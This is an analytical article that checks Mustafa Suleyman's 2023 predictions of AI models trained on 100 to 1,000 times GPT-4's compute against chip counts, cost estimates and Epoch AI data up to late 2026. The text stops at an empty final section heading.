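# Mustafa Suleyman's 2023 forecast of AI models trained on 100 to 1,000 times GPT-4's compute

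## What Suleyman said in 2023

Between August and October 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a British technology entrepreneur, told several interviewers how fast he expected the computing power behind artificial intelligence to grow. He said companies like his own would soon train models 10 times larger than GPT-4, then 100 times larger, then 1,000 times larger. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March of that year, was then the leading language model. Suleyman made the forecast at least five times in those months, with multiples ranging from 10 to 100,000 and deadlines from a few months to five years. Sometimes he meant his own company and sometimes the whole industry.

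Suleyman dropped out of Oxford to help start a telephone counselling service for young Muslims, then worked on human rights policy with the Mayor of London. In 2010 he founded DeepMind, an AI laboratory, with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. Google bought it in 2014. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that interviewed him on its podcast, he ran DeepMind's applied work, moved to a policy job at Google in 2019 and left in 2022 to start Inflection AI with Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn.

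In early May 2023, Inflection launched its only product, a chatbot called Pi, short for "personal intelligence". Pi offered conversation and advice but did not write code. Kahn (2023), in *DeepMind cofounder’s new A.I. chatbot is a good listener*, found it jarring to hear the head of an AI start-up dwell on his software's limits. The company's plans were much bigger than Pi. In June it raised $1.3 billion. *Bill Gates, along with Eric Schmidt and Nvidia, just minted another A.I. unicorn* (Shin and Kahn, 2023) lists Microsoft, Nvidia, Gates and Schmidt, the former head of Google, among the investors. Bloomberg (2023) reported that the company was also building a cluster of 22,000 H100s, Nvidia chips suited to large language models. Inflection described the cluster as the largest for AI in the world.

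About 40 people worked at Inflection when Suleyman made his forecasts. He knew firsthand what one well-funded developer had ordered. He also had investors to satisfy and a book to promote. *The Coming Wave*, written with Michael Bhaskar, came out that September, and several of the interviews were part of its publicity.

### Measuring a training run

Developers train a language model by running a vast amount of text through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the text well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s, by contrast, is the rate at which hardware performs those operations. Because the totals are so large, people usually compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors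 of ten. A model with 1,000 times the training compute of another is three orders of magnitude larger by this measure.

OpenAI never published GPT-4's training compute, so outsiders have to infer it. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the compute behind notable models, puts it at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or 21 million billion billion operations. The calculation Epoch drew on in 2023 assumed that the chips achieved 40 per cent of their peak speed; at 30 per cent, the same method would give a total a quarter lower. Even an error of a factor of two would matter little against forecasts that climb by factors of ten. On Epoch's estimate, 10 times GPT-4 means 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, 100 times means 2.1 × 10^27 and 1,000 times means 2.1 × 10^28.

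### The forecast, from August to October

The earliest version of the forecast is known only second-hand, from an online forum post dated 9 August 2023. The post quotes Suleyman as saying that models 10 times and then 100 times larger than GPT-4 would arrive "over the next 18 months". The interview it quotes has not been found. The quotation has some support, because a few weeks later Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, put almost exactly this claim to Suleyman as his known view, and Suleyman did not dispute it.

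In that podcast, released in early September, Suleyman made the forecast while arguing about open-source AI. He held that if companies went on releasing every new generation of models for anyone to use, small groups would eventually hold something like the powers of a state. Critics had thought he was attacking the models of the day, so he clarified that he meant later ones, "two or three or maybe four orders of magnitude on". He said these were close, and that models would be "1,000x larger than they currently are in the next three years". He added that even at Inflection, his own company, "with the compute that we have", models would be 100 times larger within 18 months than the current frontier models (the most capable of the time). The technology press had picked up the three-year claim by 10 September, in Future Timeline's *AI training models will be "1,000x larger in three years"* (2023).

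In the same month, The Economist filmed Suleyman in conversation with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. When the interviewer asked for a picture of life in 2028, Suleyman first said that within five years "the frontier model companies" would train models "over 1,000 times larger than what you currently see today in GPT-4", and that these would be able to plan and act over time. He had given the same multiple on the podcast, but for three years rather than five. The two statements are compatible, since a model that arrives in three years has also arrived within five, but they suggest very different speeds, and Suleyman did not explain the change.

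Suleyman gave an even shorter timeline at a panel in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Series on Emerging Technology, U.S. Foreign Policy, and World Order*, apparently held in late September, judging by the news the speakers discussed. He said models would get "100X larger in terms of compute than the current frontier" within 12 to 18 months. In the next sentence, he said that "we" would train GPT-5 and ultimately GPT-6 within 24 months. By his own account, each of those generations was a tenfold increase, so GPT-6 would be the hundredfold model, and he had given it two deadlines at least six months apart.

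Suleyman made his largest forecast on 12 October, when he said that one can predict "with very high certainty" that within five years developers will train models four or five orders of magnitude larger than GPT-4, "10,000 times or more" (The Economic Club of New York, 2023). A month earlier he had told The Economist "over 1,000 times" for the same period. In October he also promised "a GPT5 sometime in the spring" from Inflection, 10 times larger than "the previous model".

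| Date (2023) | Occasion | Multiple of GPT-4 | Deadline | Who was to do the training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 9 August | Untraced interview, quoted in a forum post | 10, then 100 | 18 months: early February 2025 | Unclear |
| Early September | 80,000 Hours | 100 | 18 months: early March 2025 | Inflection |
| Early September | 80,000 Hours | 1,000 | Three years: early September 2026 | The industry |
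| September | The Economist | Over 1,000 | Five years: September 2028 | "Frontier model companies" |
| Late September | Council on Foreign Relations | 100 | 12 to 18 months: late September 2024 to late March 2025 | The industry |
| 12 October | The Economic Club of New York | 10 | Spring 2024 | Inflection |
| 12 October | The Economic Club of New York | 10,000 to 100,000 | Five years: October 2028 | The industry |

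On the podcast, Suleyman compared future models with "current" ones and did not name GPT-4 in that sentence. GPT-4 is still the right baseline, because Wiblin named it when he restated the forecast, and Suleyman treated a GPT-4.5 as "5X larger than the current frontier" at the Council on Foreign Relations.

Some of the spread in these figures probably comes from a rule of thumb. Suleyman told the same audience that the compute behind the largest models had grown tenfold every year for a decade. At that rate, compute would grow 1,000 times in three years and 100,000 times in five, matching the podcast figure and the top of the October range. It would grow only about 32 times in 18 months, less than the hundredfold increase he gave for that period. The figure he gave The Economist is well below the trend.

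### What "larger" measured

One model can be larger than another in parameters or in training compute, and people also speak loosely of size when they mean the cluster of chips. The choice changes the forecast enormously. A common approximation links parameters and compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers concluded from work on a model named Chinchilla that a developer with a growing compute budget should increase N and D in equal proportion. A model trained this way with 1,000 times the compute would have only about 32 times the parameters, because 32 × 32 is roughly 1,000. A model with 1,000 times the parameters would need a million times the compute, or about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

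Suleyman almost certainly meant compute. In the film for The Economist, right after giving the thousandfold figure, he said that new capabilities tend to emerge with each order of magnitude, "that is 10x more compute used". On the podcast he described the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as a fivefold rise and called it "a huge multiple of total training FLOPS". In his talk to the Economic Club he referred to "computational consumption". Only the August quotation lacks such an explanation, and it is natural to read it the same way.

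His remarks about parameters also suggest that he didn't measure progress by parameter count. He told Wiblin that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and that three years later people were getting similar capabilities from 1.5 or 2 billion. He expected the number needed for similar capabilities to keep falling for another three to five years.

Suleyman told the Council on Foreign Relations that DeepMind's 2013 Atari-playing program took two petaflops of computation, a petaflop being a million billion operations, and that the largest models now took five billion times more. That comes to 10^25 FLOP, about half of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. He did not say which model he had in mind, so this is weak support for Epoch's estimate, but it is good evidence that he was counting total operations.

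The fair test of Suleyman's forecasts is the raw number of operations used in training, not effective compute, which also counts gains from better algorithms. He talked about compute used when he explained his multiples, and he treated efficiency as a separate trend that made existing capabilities cheaper. Using effective compute would make the forecasts easier to meet, since a developer could reach 100 times GPT-4 with far fewer than 100 times the operations.

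Suleyman's claim about the cluster is more likely to cause confusion. Silicon UK's *Microsoft-Backed Chatbot Maker Inflection AI Raises $1.3bn* reports him saying that Inflection's new machine would have about three times the computing power used to train GPT-4. Taken literally, this compares a rate, the machine's speed, with a total, the computation used in training. A cluster three times as fast as OpenAI's could repeat the GPT-4 run in a third of the time, or do three times as much work in the same time. It could also do 30 times as much if the company ran it ten times as long. The threefold figure is therefore not a forecast of any model's size, although it does raise the question of how the same machine was supposed to produce a model 100 times larger than GPT-4 within 18 months.

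Suleyman was also careless with the history. He said more than once that GPT-4 took 10 times the compute of GPT-3 and 100 times that of GPT-2. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gives 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP for its training, and by Epoch's estimate GPT-4 took about 67 times as much. So when he spoke of a "GPT-5" or a "GPT-6", he meant models trained with 10 or 100 times GPT-4's compute. Whether he was right depends on those multiples, not on the products OpenAI later sold under such names.

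### Who "we" were

Suleyman switched between forecasts about his company, Inflection, and forecasts about the industry. On the podcast he said that "we", meaning the leading developers together, would train models 1,000 times larger in three years, and that "even at Inflection" the figure would be 100 times in 18 months. "Even" implies that bigger rivals would do at least as well as Inflection, so the 18-month claim is also a forecast about the industry. At the Council on Foreign Relations he made that forecast explicitly, without tying it to a particular company.

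Suleyman told The Economist that he meant "those of us at the very cutting edge" who train the largest models. That group includes Inflection, but any one company in it could make the prediction true.

The hundredfold claim for Inflection needs more caution, because Suleyman did not stick to it even within the hour. Wiblin asked whether the company's plan to train a model 10 or 100 times larger than GPT-4 might speed up a dangerous race. Suleyman did not dispute the numbers, but said a training run "at that scale" did not worry him. Later Wiblin asked whether people would be amazed, within a year, by models with 100 times GPT-4's compute. Suleyman said only that Inflection would be "significantly larger than 4 in time". By October the promise was a tenfold model in the spring. The plan was roughly the same after the company announced Inflection-2 in November, when The Decoder reported that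 the next model would be about ten times larger and arrive in about six months. That comparison seems to be with Inflection-2, and it is again unclear whether "larger" refers to compute or parameters, since the article describes Inflection-2's size in parameters.

Suleyman also had better information about Inflection than about the rest of the industry. He could see Inflection's chip orders, and he told Wiblin that the company disclosed them so that outsiders could work out what it would be able to train. His forecast for the industry was an informed guess, because rival firms did not publish such numbers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently said that the company was not training GPT-5, which Suleyman plainly did not believe, and Suleyman complained that Google DeepMind ought to declare how many FLOP its Gemini model took.

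### The deadlines

The earliest deadline was spring 2024, for Inflection's tenfold model. The deadlines for the hundredfold forecasts were all in early 2025: the start of February for the August version, the start of March for the podcast's claim about Inflection, and the end of March at the latest for the Council on Foreign Relations version. The deadline for the podcast's thousandfold forecast was early September 2026.

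In each case Suleyman spoke of training models, not releasing them. A developer that finished a large enough run in February 2025 would therefore have met an 18-month deadline, even if it kept the model private until the summer. A run that had only started by the deadline would not count on any natural reading, because the model would not yet have been trained with that much compute.

Two of Suleyman's forecasts are still open. His forecast to The Economist, of models trained on more than 1,000 times GPT-4's compute (above 2.1 × 10^28 FLOP), runs until September 2028. His Economic Club forecast runs until October 2028 and would require at least ten times that much compute.

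## What the forecasts required in growth, chips and money

Suleyman's forecasts are easier to compare as yearly growth rates. For compute to grow M-fold in T years, it has to grow by a factor of M^(1/T) each year. A hundredfold increase in 18 months requires growth by a factor of about 21.5 a year. A thousandfold increase requires a factor of 10 a year over three years, but only about 4 a year over five.

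The obvious comparison for Suleyman's forecast is how fast training compute was already growing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, gives a growth rate of 5 times a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 6 times.

| Forecast | Growth needed per year | Growth over the same period at 5 times a year (at 4 to 6 times) |
|---|---|---|
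| 100 times in 18 months | 21 times | 11 times (8 to 15) |
| 1,000 times in three years | 10 times | 125 times (64 to 216) |
| 1,000 times in five years | 4 times | 3,125 times (1,024 to 7,776) |
| 10,000 to 100,000 times in five years | 6 to 10 times | 3,125 times (1,024 to 7,776) |

The 18-month forecast required about nine times more compute than the trend would produce, and the three-year forecast eight times more. The five-year forecast to The Economist was below the trend, and continued growth at even the bottom of Epoch's range would be enough to meet it.

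These rates are measured from September 2023, six months after GPT-4's release. Measured from the release itself, the hundredfold forecast requires compute to grow tenfold a year, and the thousandfold forecast about sevenfold. Both rates are still above the trend, which would reach about 25 times GPT-4's compute by March 2025 and 280 times by September 2026.

Suleyman could have known about the slower trend, because Epoch AI had already found in 2022 that training compute had been growing about fourfold a year since 2010. Epoch later checked growth rates of 4 and 5 times a year by projecting forward from GPT-3, released in May 2020. The lower rate gave 1 × 10^25 FLOP for March 2023 and the higher rate gave 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 falls between the two.

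### Where tenfold a year came from

In May 2023, before the autumn interviews, Suleyman had already used his rule of thumb that compute grows tenfold a year, in the No Priors podcast episode *Will Everyone Have a Personal AI?*. He used the same starting point, DeepMind's 2013 Atari program. He said the largest models of 2023 were Inflection's own, at 10 billion petaFLOP, or 10^25 FLOP, and called the increase "nine orders of magnitude in nine years".

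The three-year forecast matches this rule, and so does the 18-month one if Suleyman was counting from GPT-4's release. He never said he derived either forecast from the rule.

The division is roughly right, but the Atari program was a poor starting point because it wasn't one of the largest models of its day. Epoch AI lists a language model from Johns Hopkins University that took 5.4 × 10^16 FLOP in September 2010, 27 times as much as the Atari program used three years later. From that model to Inflection's 10^25 FLOP, compute grew by a factor of about 4.5 a year. The result depends heavily on which two models one compares, but Epoch's fit to all its notable models since 2010 gives almost the same factor, 4.4.

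Language models may also have made tenfold growth seem normal. Epoch AI found that the compute used to train notable language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year between June 2017 and May 2024. These models started far behind the largest AI systems of other kinds and were catching up. Among the largest language models, growth slowed to a factor of about 5 a year around mid-2020, three years before Suleyman projected the faster rate into the future.

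### What Inflection's cluster could do

Suleyman's claim about Inflection is easier to check, because he said how many chips it had. In June 2023 NVIDIA described a working cluster of 3,584 H100s that Inflection had helped develop. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that 6,000 were running by early September and that all 22,000 would be running by December. He also said the company was adding 1,000 to 2,000 a month, a rate that would have brought the total to at most 14,000 by the end of the year.

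Inflection AI gave the full cluster's peak speed as 22 exaFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, the number format then usual for training. That is 22 × 10^18 operations a second, or 10^15 per chip. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so a fair calculation uses 40 per cent of the peak, the same utilisation as in the GPT-4 estimate:

22,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 8.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s

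A four-month run at that speed would use about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, a little over 4 times GPT-4's training compute. Running the whole cluster continuously for 18 months would use about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, or 20 times GPT-4's compute. The 18-month figure overstates what Inflection could have done, since the cluster was not yet complete and the company also needed chips to run Pi. Training a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute would have taken seven and a half years.

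Training with 8-bit rather than 16-bit numbers would have raised the 18-month ceiling to about 40 times GPT-4, because an H100 does roughly twice as many 8-bit operations a second. But the coarser rounding makes training harder to keep stable. To reach 100 times in 16-bit arithmetic, Inflection would have needed 110,000 H100s for the full 18 months, or about 500,000 for a four-month run, whereas Suleyman had spoken of training "with the compute that we have".

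Suleyman had been more cautious in June, when Shin and Kahn reported him saying that the cluster would allow models "at least an order of magnitude larger" than GPT-4. The full cluster could have trained a model 10 times larger than GPT-4 in about nine months. By September he expected a model ten times larger than the one he had described in June, although the planned cluster was still the same size.

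His October promise of a tenfold model by spring 2024 would have been difficult but possible to meet. A run that started on the full cluster in December would have finished in mid-April using 8-bit arithmetic, but not until around September using 16-bit. The promise would have been easier to meet if the "previous model" in his comparison was one of Inflection's own.

Some of the confusion may come from Suleyman's claim that the cluster had three times the compute used for GPT-4. In August 2023, a commenter on an online forum compared this to confusing watts with watt-hours. At 40 per cent utilisation, the cluster would have to run for about 12 weeks to perform three times the computation used for GPT-4.

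### How long a run can last

A developer short of chips can train for longer, but beyond some length a run stops being worthwhile. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a rival that starts later and finishes on the same day can use newer ones and may end up with a better model.

If progress multiplies what a developer can do by e^g each year, the value of a training run that lasts L years and ends on a fixed date is proportional to L × e^(−gL). A longer run has more time to compute but must start earlier, with less advanced algorithms and hardware, and the best length is L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and hardware price-performance 1.35-fold, or about 4-fold together. That makes g about 1.4 and the best length 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of roughly 6 to 14 months.

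Most of this limit comes from better algorithms, which do not count towards Suleyman's multiples. A developer who cared only about the number of operations could sensibly train for more than three years, but companies also care about how good the model is. For Inflection, a nine-month limit lowers the ceiling from 20 times GPT-4's compute to 10 times, the figure Suleyman gave in June.

Under the same limit, the three-year forecast of 1,000 times GPT-4's compute required about 2.2 million H100s running for nine months at 40 per cent utilisation. In November 2026, two months after the forecast's deadline, the largest data centre known to Epoch AI was Colossus 2 in Memphis, which had the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. It would need about 13 months for the same run.

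Longer training runs account for part of the historical growth in compute, so the limit on their length also affects the five-year forecast. Epoch AI found that training time had grown 1.4 times a year since 2020 and expected it to reach the limit around May 2027. If training time then stopped growing and nothing else grew faster to compensate, total growth would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6. Compute on the trend line would still grow about 2,000 times between September 2023 and September 2028, twice the growth Suleyman forecast to The Economist.

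### The $10 billion run

In the 80,000 Hours interview in which he predicted models 1,000 times larger within three years, Suleyman dismissed talk of a training run costing $10 billion, saying it was "many years away, five years away, at least". He named no one, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had suggested a month earlier that "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model", according to *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024).

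Wiblin wondered whether people were confusing compute with money, since compute would be much cheaper by the time anyone used 100 times as much. Suleyman replied that the saving would be small, because each new generation of chips gives only 2 to 3 times more FLOP per dollar. With a cost for GPT-4, his two predictions can therefore be checked against each other.

Published figures for that cost differ because they measure different things. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated $40 million for the final run, counting energy and the value the hardware lost while OpenAI was using it. The paper's alternative method, based on chip rental prices, gives results about twice as high on average. Sam Altman put the cost at "more than" $100 million, according to Meyer, without explaining what he included.

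At a constant price per operation, a training run 1,000 times larger than GPT-4's would cost $40 billion on the lowest estimate and $100 billion on Altman's. Better chips lower that cost, and Nvidia introduces a new generation about every two years, so one or two should arrive in three years. The last column uses the 49 per cent annual improvement that Epoch AI has measured since 2023.

| Cost of GPT-4 | 1,000 times larger, one chip generation later | Two generations later | At 49 per cent a year for three years |
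|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $13 billion to $20 billion | $4 billion to $10 billion | $12 billion |
| $100 million | $33 billion to $50 billion | $11 billion to $25 billion | $30 billion |

Both predictions can hold only with the lowest estimate of GPT-4's cost and two full generations of better chips. With any other combination of cost estimate and chip improvement, training a model on 1,000 times GPT-4's compute in September 2026 would cost more than $10 billion, two years before Suleyman thought a run that expensive was possible.

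Suleyman doubted the $10 billion run because he could not see how anyone would "squeeze $10 billion worth of training into six months". At the lowest estimate of GPT-4's cost per operation, $10 billion would buy 250 times GPT-4's compute. Doing that much in six months would take about 830,000 H100s, 38 times Inflection's planned cluster. That did seem absurd in 2023, but it makes the conflict with his own forecast worse, because the model he expected within three years needed four times as much compute.

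These costs also leave out most of the money a developer needs upfront. Cottier and colleagues estimated that buying the hardware used for GPT-4 cost $800 million, 20 times their estimate for the training run. Scaling that up 1,000 times and adjusting for three years of cheaper chips gives about $240 billion. A run three times as long would need a third of the hardware, which would cost about $80 billion.

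Training Inflection's own hundredfold model on chips one generation better than GPT-4's would have cost $1.3 billion to $2 billion on the lowest estimate and $3.3 billion to $5 billion on Altman's. Inflection AI had raised $1.525 billion in total, and some of the latest round was cloud credit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Startup Builds Supercomputer with 22,000 Nvidia's H100 Compute GPUs*.

The forecast to The Economist fits the $10 billion remark much better. After five years of chip improvement at Epoch AI's rate, a run 1,000 times larger than GPT-4 would cost roughly $5 billion to $14 billion. The October forecast does not fit, because a run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4 would cost $54 billion or more, and one 100,000 times larger would cost over $500 billion. Chip supply would also be a problem. Epoch estimated that manufacturers could supply enough chips for a run 5,000 to 300,000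 times larger than GPT-4, but by 2030 rather than 2028.

So far the $10 billion remark has held up. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch's data up to July 2026, puts the cost of the most expensive known run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times that of GPT-4. Companies' total spending on compute is far higher. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at just under $10 billion between July and September 2026. But any one run may account for only a small share of such spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went on the final training runs of the models it released.

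## How much compute was used from 2023 to 2026

The largest training run with a published estimate used about 24 times GPT-4's compute. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, used that run to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. Suleyman had forecast a run about four times that size by March 2025 and one about forty times that size by September 2026.

Companies rarely publish their training compute, so most figures are indirect estimates. Epoch AI multiplies the number of parameters by the amount of training text where a developer discloses both, or the number of chips by their running time where it can find those. If it has neither pair of figures, it estimates compute from benchmark scores, since models trained on more compute tend to score higher. When Epoch tried this method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent range of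 1.1 to 5. For one model, DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was more than four times the true figure.

Epoch does not use benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning models, because the extra computation these models use to work through a problem before answering also raises their scores. Its list therefore has no estimate for several leading models of 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

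### Inflection and Microsoft

Inflection reported that Inflection-2, announced in November 2023, took 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about half of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. In March 2024 the company said that Inflection-2.5 had used 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute. That would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than Inflection-2, but Epoch assumes that Inflection-2.5 used at least as much as Inflection-2 because it scored better.

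Suleyman had promised a model 10 times larger than GPT-4 by that spring. Inflection fell short by a factor of 20 to 25, and Inflection-2.5 was not 10 times larger than Inflection-2 either.

Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff that month, which effectively ended any chance that Inflection would train a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute by March 2025. He became Microsoft's AI chief, but according to Bloomberg (2025), the company's agreement with OpenAI limited what he could build until the two companies renegotiated it. In August 2025 Microsoft said it had trained MAI-1-preview, an early in-house language model, on about 15,000 H100s, fewer than Inflection had planned to have by the end of 2023. Running that many chips for four months at 40 per cent utilisation would provide about 3 times GPT-4's compute.

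### The 18-month deadline

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 | Epoch's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2 | November 2023 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 0.5 | High |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.4 | Low |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.7 | Low |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.8 | High |
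| Grok-3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 22 | High |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 3 | Low |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 7 | Speculative |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 | 24 | Not graded |

The forecast of 100 times GPT-4's compute was wrong under every reading of its deadline. Grok-3 was the largest known model at the time, and Epoch's estimate of its training compute would have to be too low by a factor of 4.5 for the forecast to have come true. That estimate is close to 25 times GPT-4's compute, which is where growth of 5 times a year would have led by March 2025.

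xAI was well ahead of the other companies. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most state-of-the-art models used less than 3 times its compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

GPT-4.5 may have used more compute than the table suggests. In the same article, Epoch used a figure of around $200 million for GPT-4.5's main training phase and put the cost of Grok 4 at around $500 million. If OpenAI and xAI paid similar prices per operation, GPT-4.5 used about 10 times GPT-4's compute. A footnote gives a cost for GPT-4.5 that is even closer to Grok 4's. Even if GPT-4.5 used as much compute as Grok 4, that would be far less than 100 times GPT-4's.

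GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5. In 2023, Suleyman used "GPT-5" as shorthand for a model with ten times GPT-4's compute, but OpenAI's GPT-5 may have used far less than that.

### The three-year deadline

In 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but newer models have almost certainly overtaken it. The best documented is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out on 3 September 2026, within days of Suleyman's three-year deadline. OpenAI said it was the company's largest training run so far and used more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman repeated the chip count but declined to discuss the model's size.

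OpenAI has not published a FLOP figure for Astra, but the chip count allows a rough estimate. The chips belong to Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation, as its chief executive, Jensen Huang, confirmed in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). Each can do about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 per cent utilisation, a six-month run would use:

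100,000 chips × 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 1.58 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP

This is about 70 times GPT-4's compute. The length of the run is a guess. On 12 March 2026, just under six months before the release, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was training a model at the site (quoted in *GPT 6*). A longer run or 8-bit arithmetic could have taken Astra past 100 times GPT-4's compute, though neither would bring it close to 1,000 times. Suleyman expected a model 100 times the size of GPT-4 about a year and a half earlier.

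Less is known about Anthropic's largest models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, found no reliable compute estimates for recent models, but it cited leaked information that Mythos belonged to a new tier of models larger than Opus.

The available hardware makes it very unlikely that a secret run met the three-year forecast. According to Epoch AI's data on large data centres, the site that could have done the most computation in the nine months before the deadline was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic. It grew from the equivalent of 300,000 H100s to a projected 820,000 in that time. If Anthropic had used the whole site for one training run throughout, at 40 per cent utilisation, the run would have used about 280 times GPT-4's compute. Using 8-bit arithmetic would roughly double that.

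A developer could in principle have combined several sites. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Training a model with 1,000 times GPT-4's compute would have occupied all of them for nearly a year, leaving none to run ChatGPT.

### Why single runs lagged behind capacity

OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, but the company also used its chips for work other than training its largest models. On Epoch's published estimates, no model OpenAI released in those two years used 17 times as much training compute as GPT-4, and GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5.

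One was a new way of training. Developers first train a language model to predict text (pre-training) and then refine its behaviour (post-training). Until 2024, they typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found that reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from which attempts succeed, made extra post-training much more productive. Epoch AI estimates that these methods could match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a developer could cut its pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million while still spending $2 million on post-training.

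OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have needed more experiments and more training problems than it had ready. It was also falling behind Anthropic in coding and wanted a new model quickly. Epoch thinks the company therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. Epoch expected this saving to be temporary, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon take up a large share of the budget, and Astra seems to confirm that prediction.

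The cost of serving users also pushed developers towards smaller models. After GPT-4's release, demand rose so quickly that running a model became a large part of its total cost. In 2025, about half of OpenAI's computing went on serving users. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) estimated from prices and response speeds that GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, had around 200 billion parameters, compared with 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. Developers made up for the smaller size by training on more text, including text written by larger models. Epoch estimates that GPT-4o still took nearly twice GPT-4's training compute, so the drop in parameters overstates how far training runs fell behind the forecast.

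Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research spending in 2024, and experiments took most of the rest. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) put the final runs' share at 12 per cent at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. These are shares of spending, but experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs' share of the computing operations performed is probably somewhat higher.

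OpenAI was far from a hundredfold run in 2024. Its capacity grew that year from about 103,000 H100 equivalents to 386,000. If growth was steady and utilisation was 40 per cent, the whole fleet could have performed about 130 times GPT-4's training compute over the year, so a hundredfold run would have needed more than three quarters of the fleet's output. The final training runs actually received less than a tenth of the fleet's time. A tenth would have provided about 13 times GPT-4's compute, shared among all the models OpenAI trained.

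Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, made a similar point in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. A run of 10^27 FLOP, or 48 times GPT-4's compute, would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months in early 2025, which he called "pretty irresponsible". He did not expect a pre-training run of that size until 2027. If the estimate for Astra is about right, OpenAI did one a year earlier.

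### When a hundredfold run became possible

By the end of 2025, a single site could have trained a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute in a few months. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do 23 GPT-4-scale runs a month, or about 70 in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's training took. At that rate, a single run with 100 times GPT-4's compute would have taken a little over four months. If it had started when the site reached that capacity in October 2025, it would have finished around the end of February 2026, a year after Suleyman's deadline. Suleyman works at Microsoft, though OpenAI also uses the site.

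Capacity has grown quickly since then. xAI's Colossus 2 went from the equivalent of 280,000 H100s in October 2025 to 560,000 in April 2026 and 1.5 million by November. It could now complete a training run using 100 times GPT-4's compute in five or six weeks. New Carlisle draws more power, 1,037 megawatts to Colossus 2's 946 in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), but Colossus 2 does more computing per watt. Huang also mentioned plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for OpenAI's next models. If they are the same generation as Astra's, a six-month run on all of them would use about 270 times GPT-4's compute.

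The five-year forecast of more than 1,000 times GPT-4's compute by September 2028 therefore looks feasible. Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion site will have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s at the start of 2028, enough to train a model with 1,000 times GPT-4's compute in about five and a half months. Construction could be delayed, and Meta may use the chips for something else, as OpenAI did. The leading developers could still increase their share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five with the most computing power probably used less than half of those chips at the end of 2025.

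### Counting better algorithms

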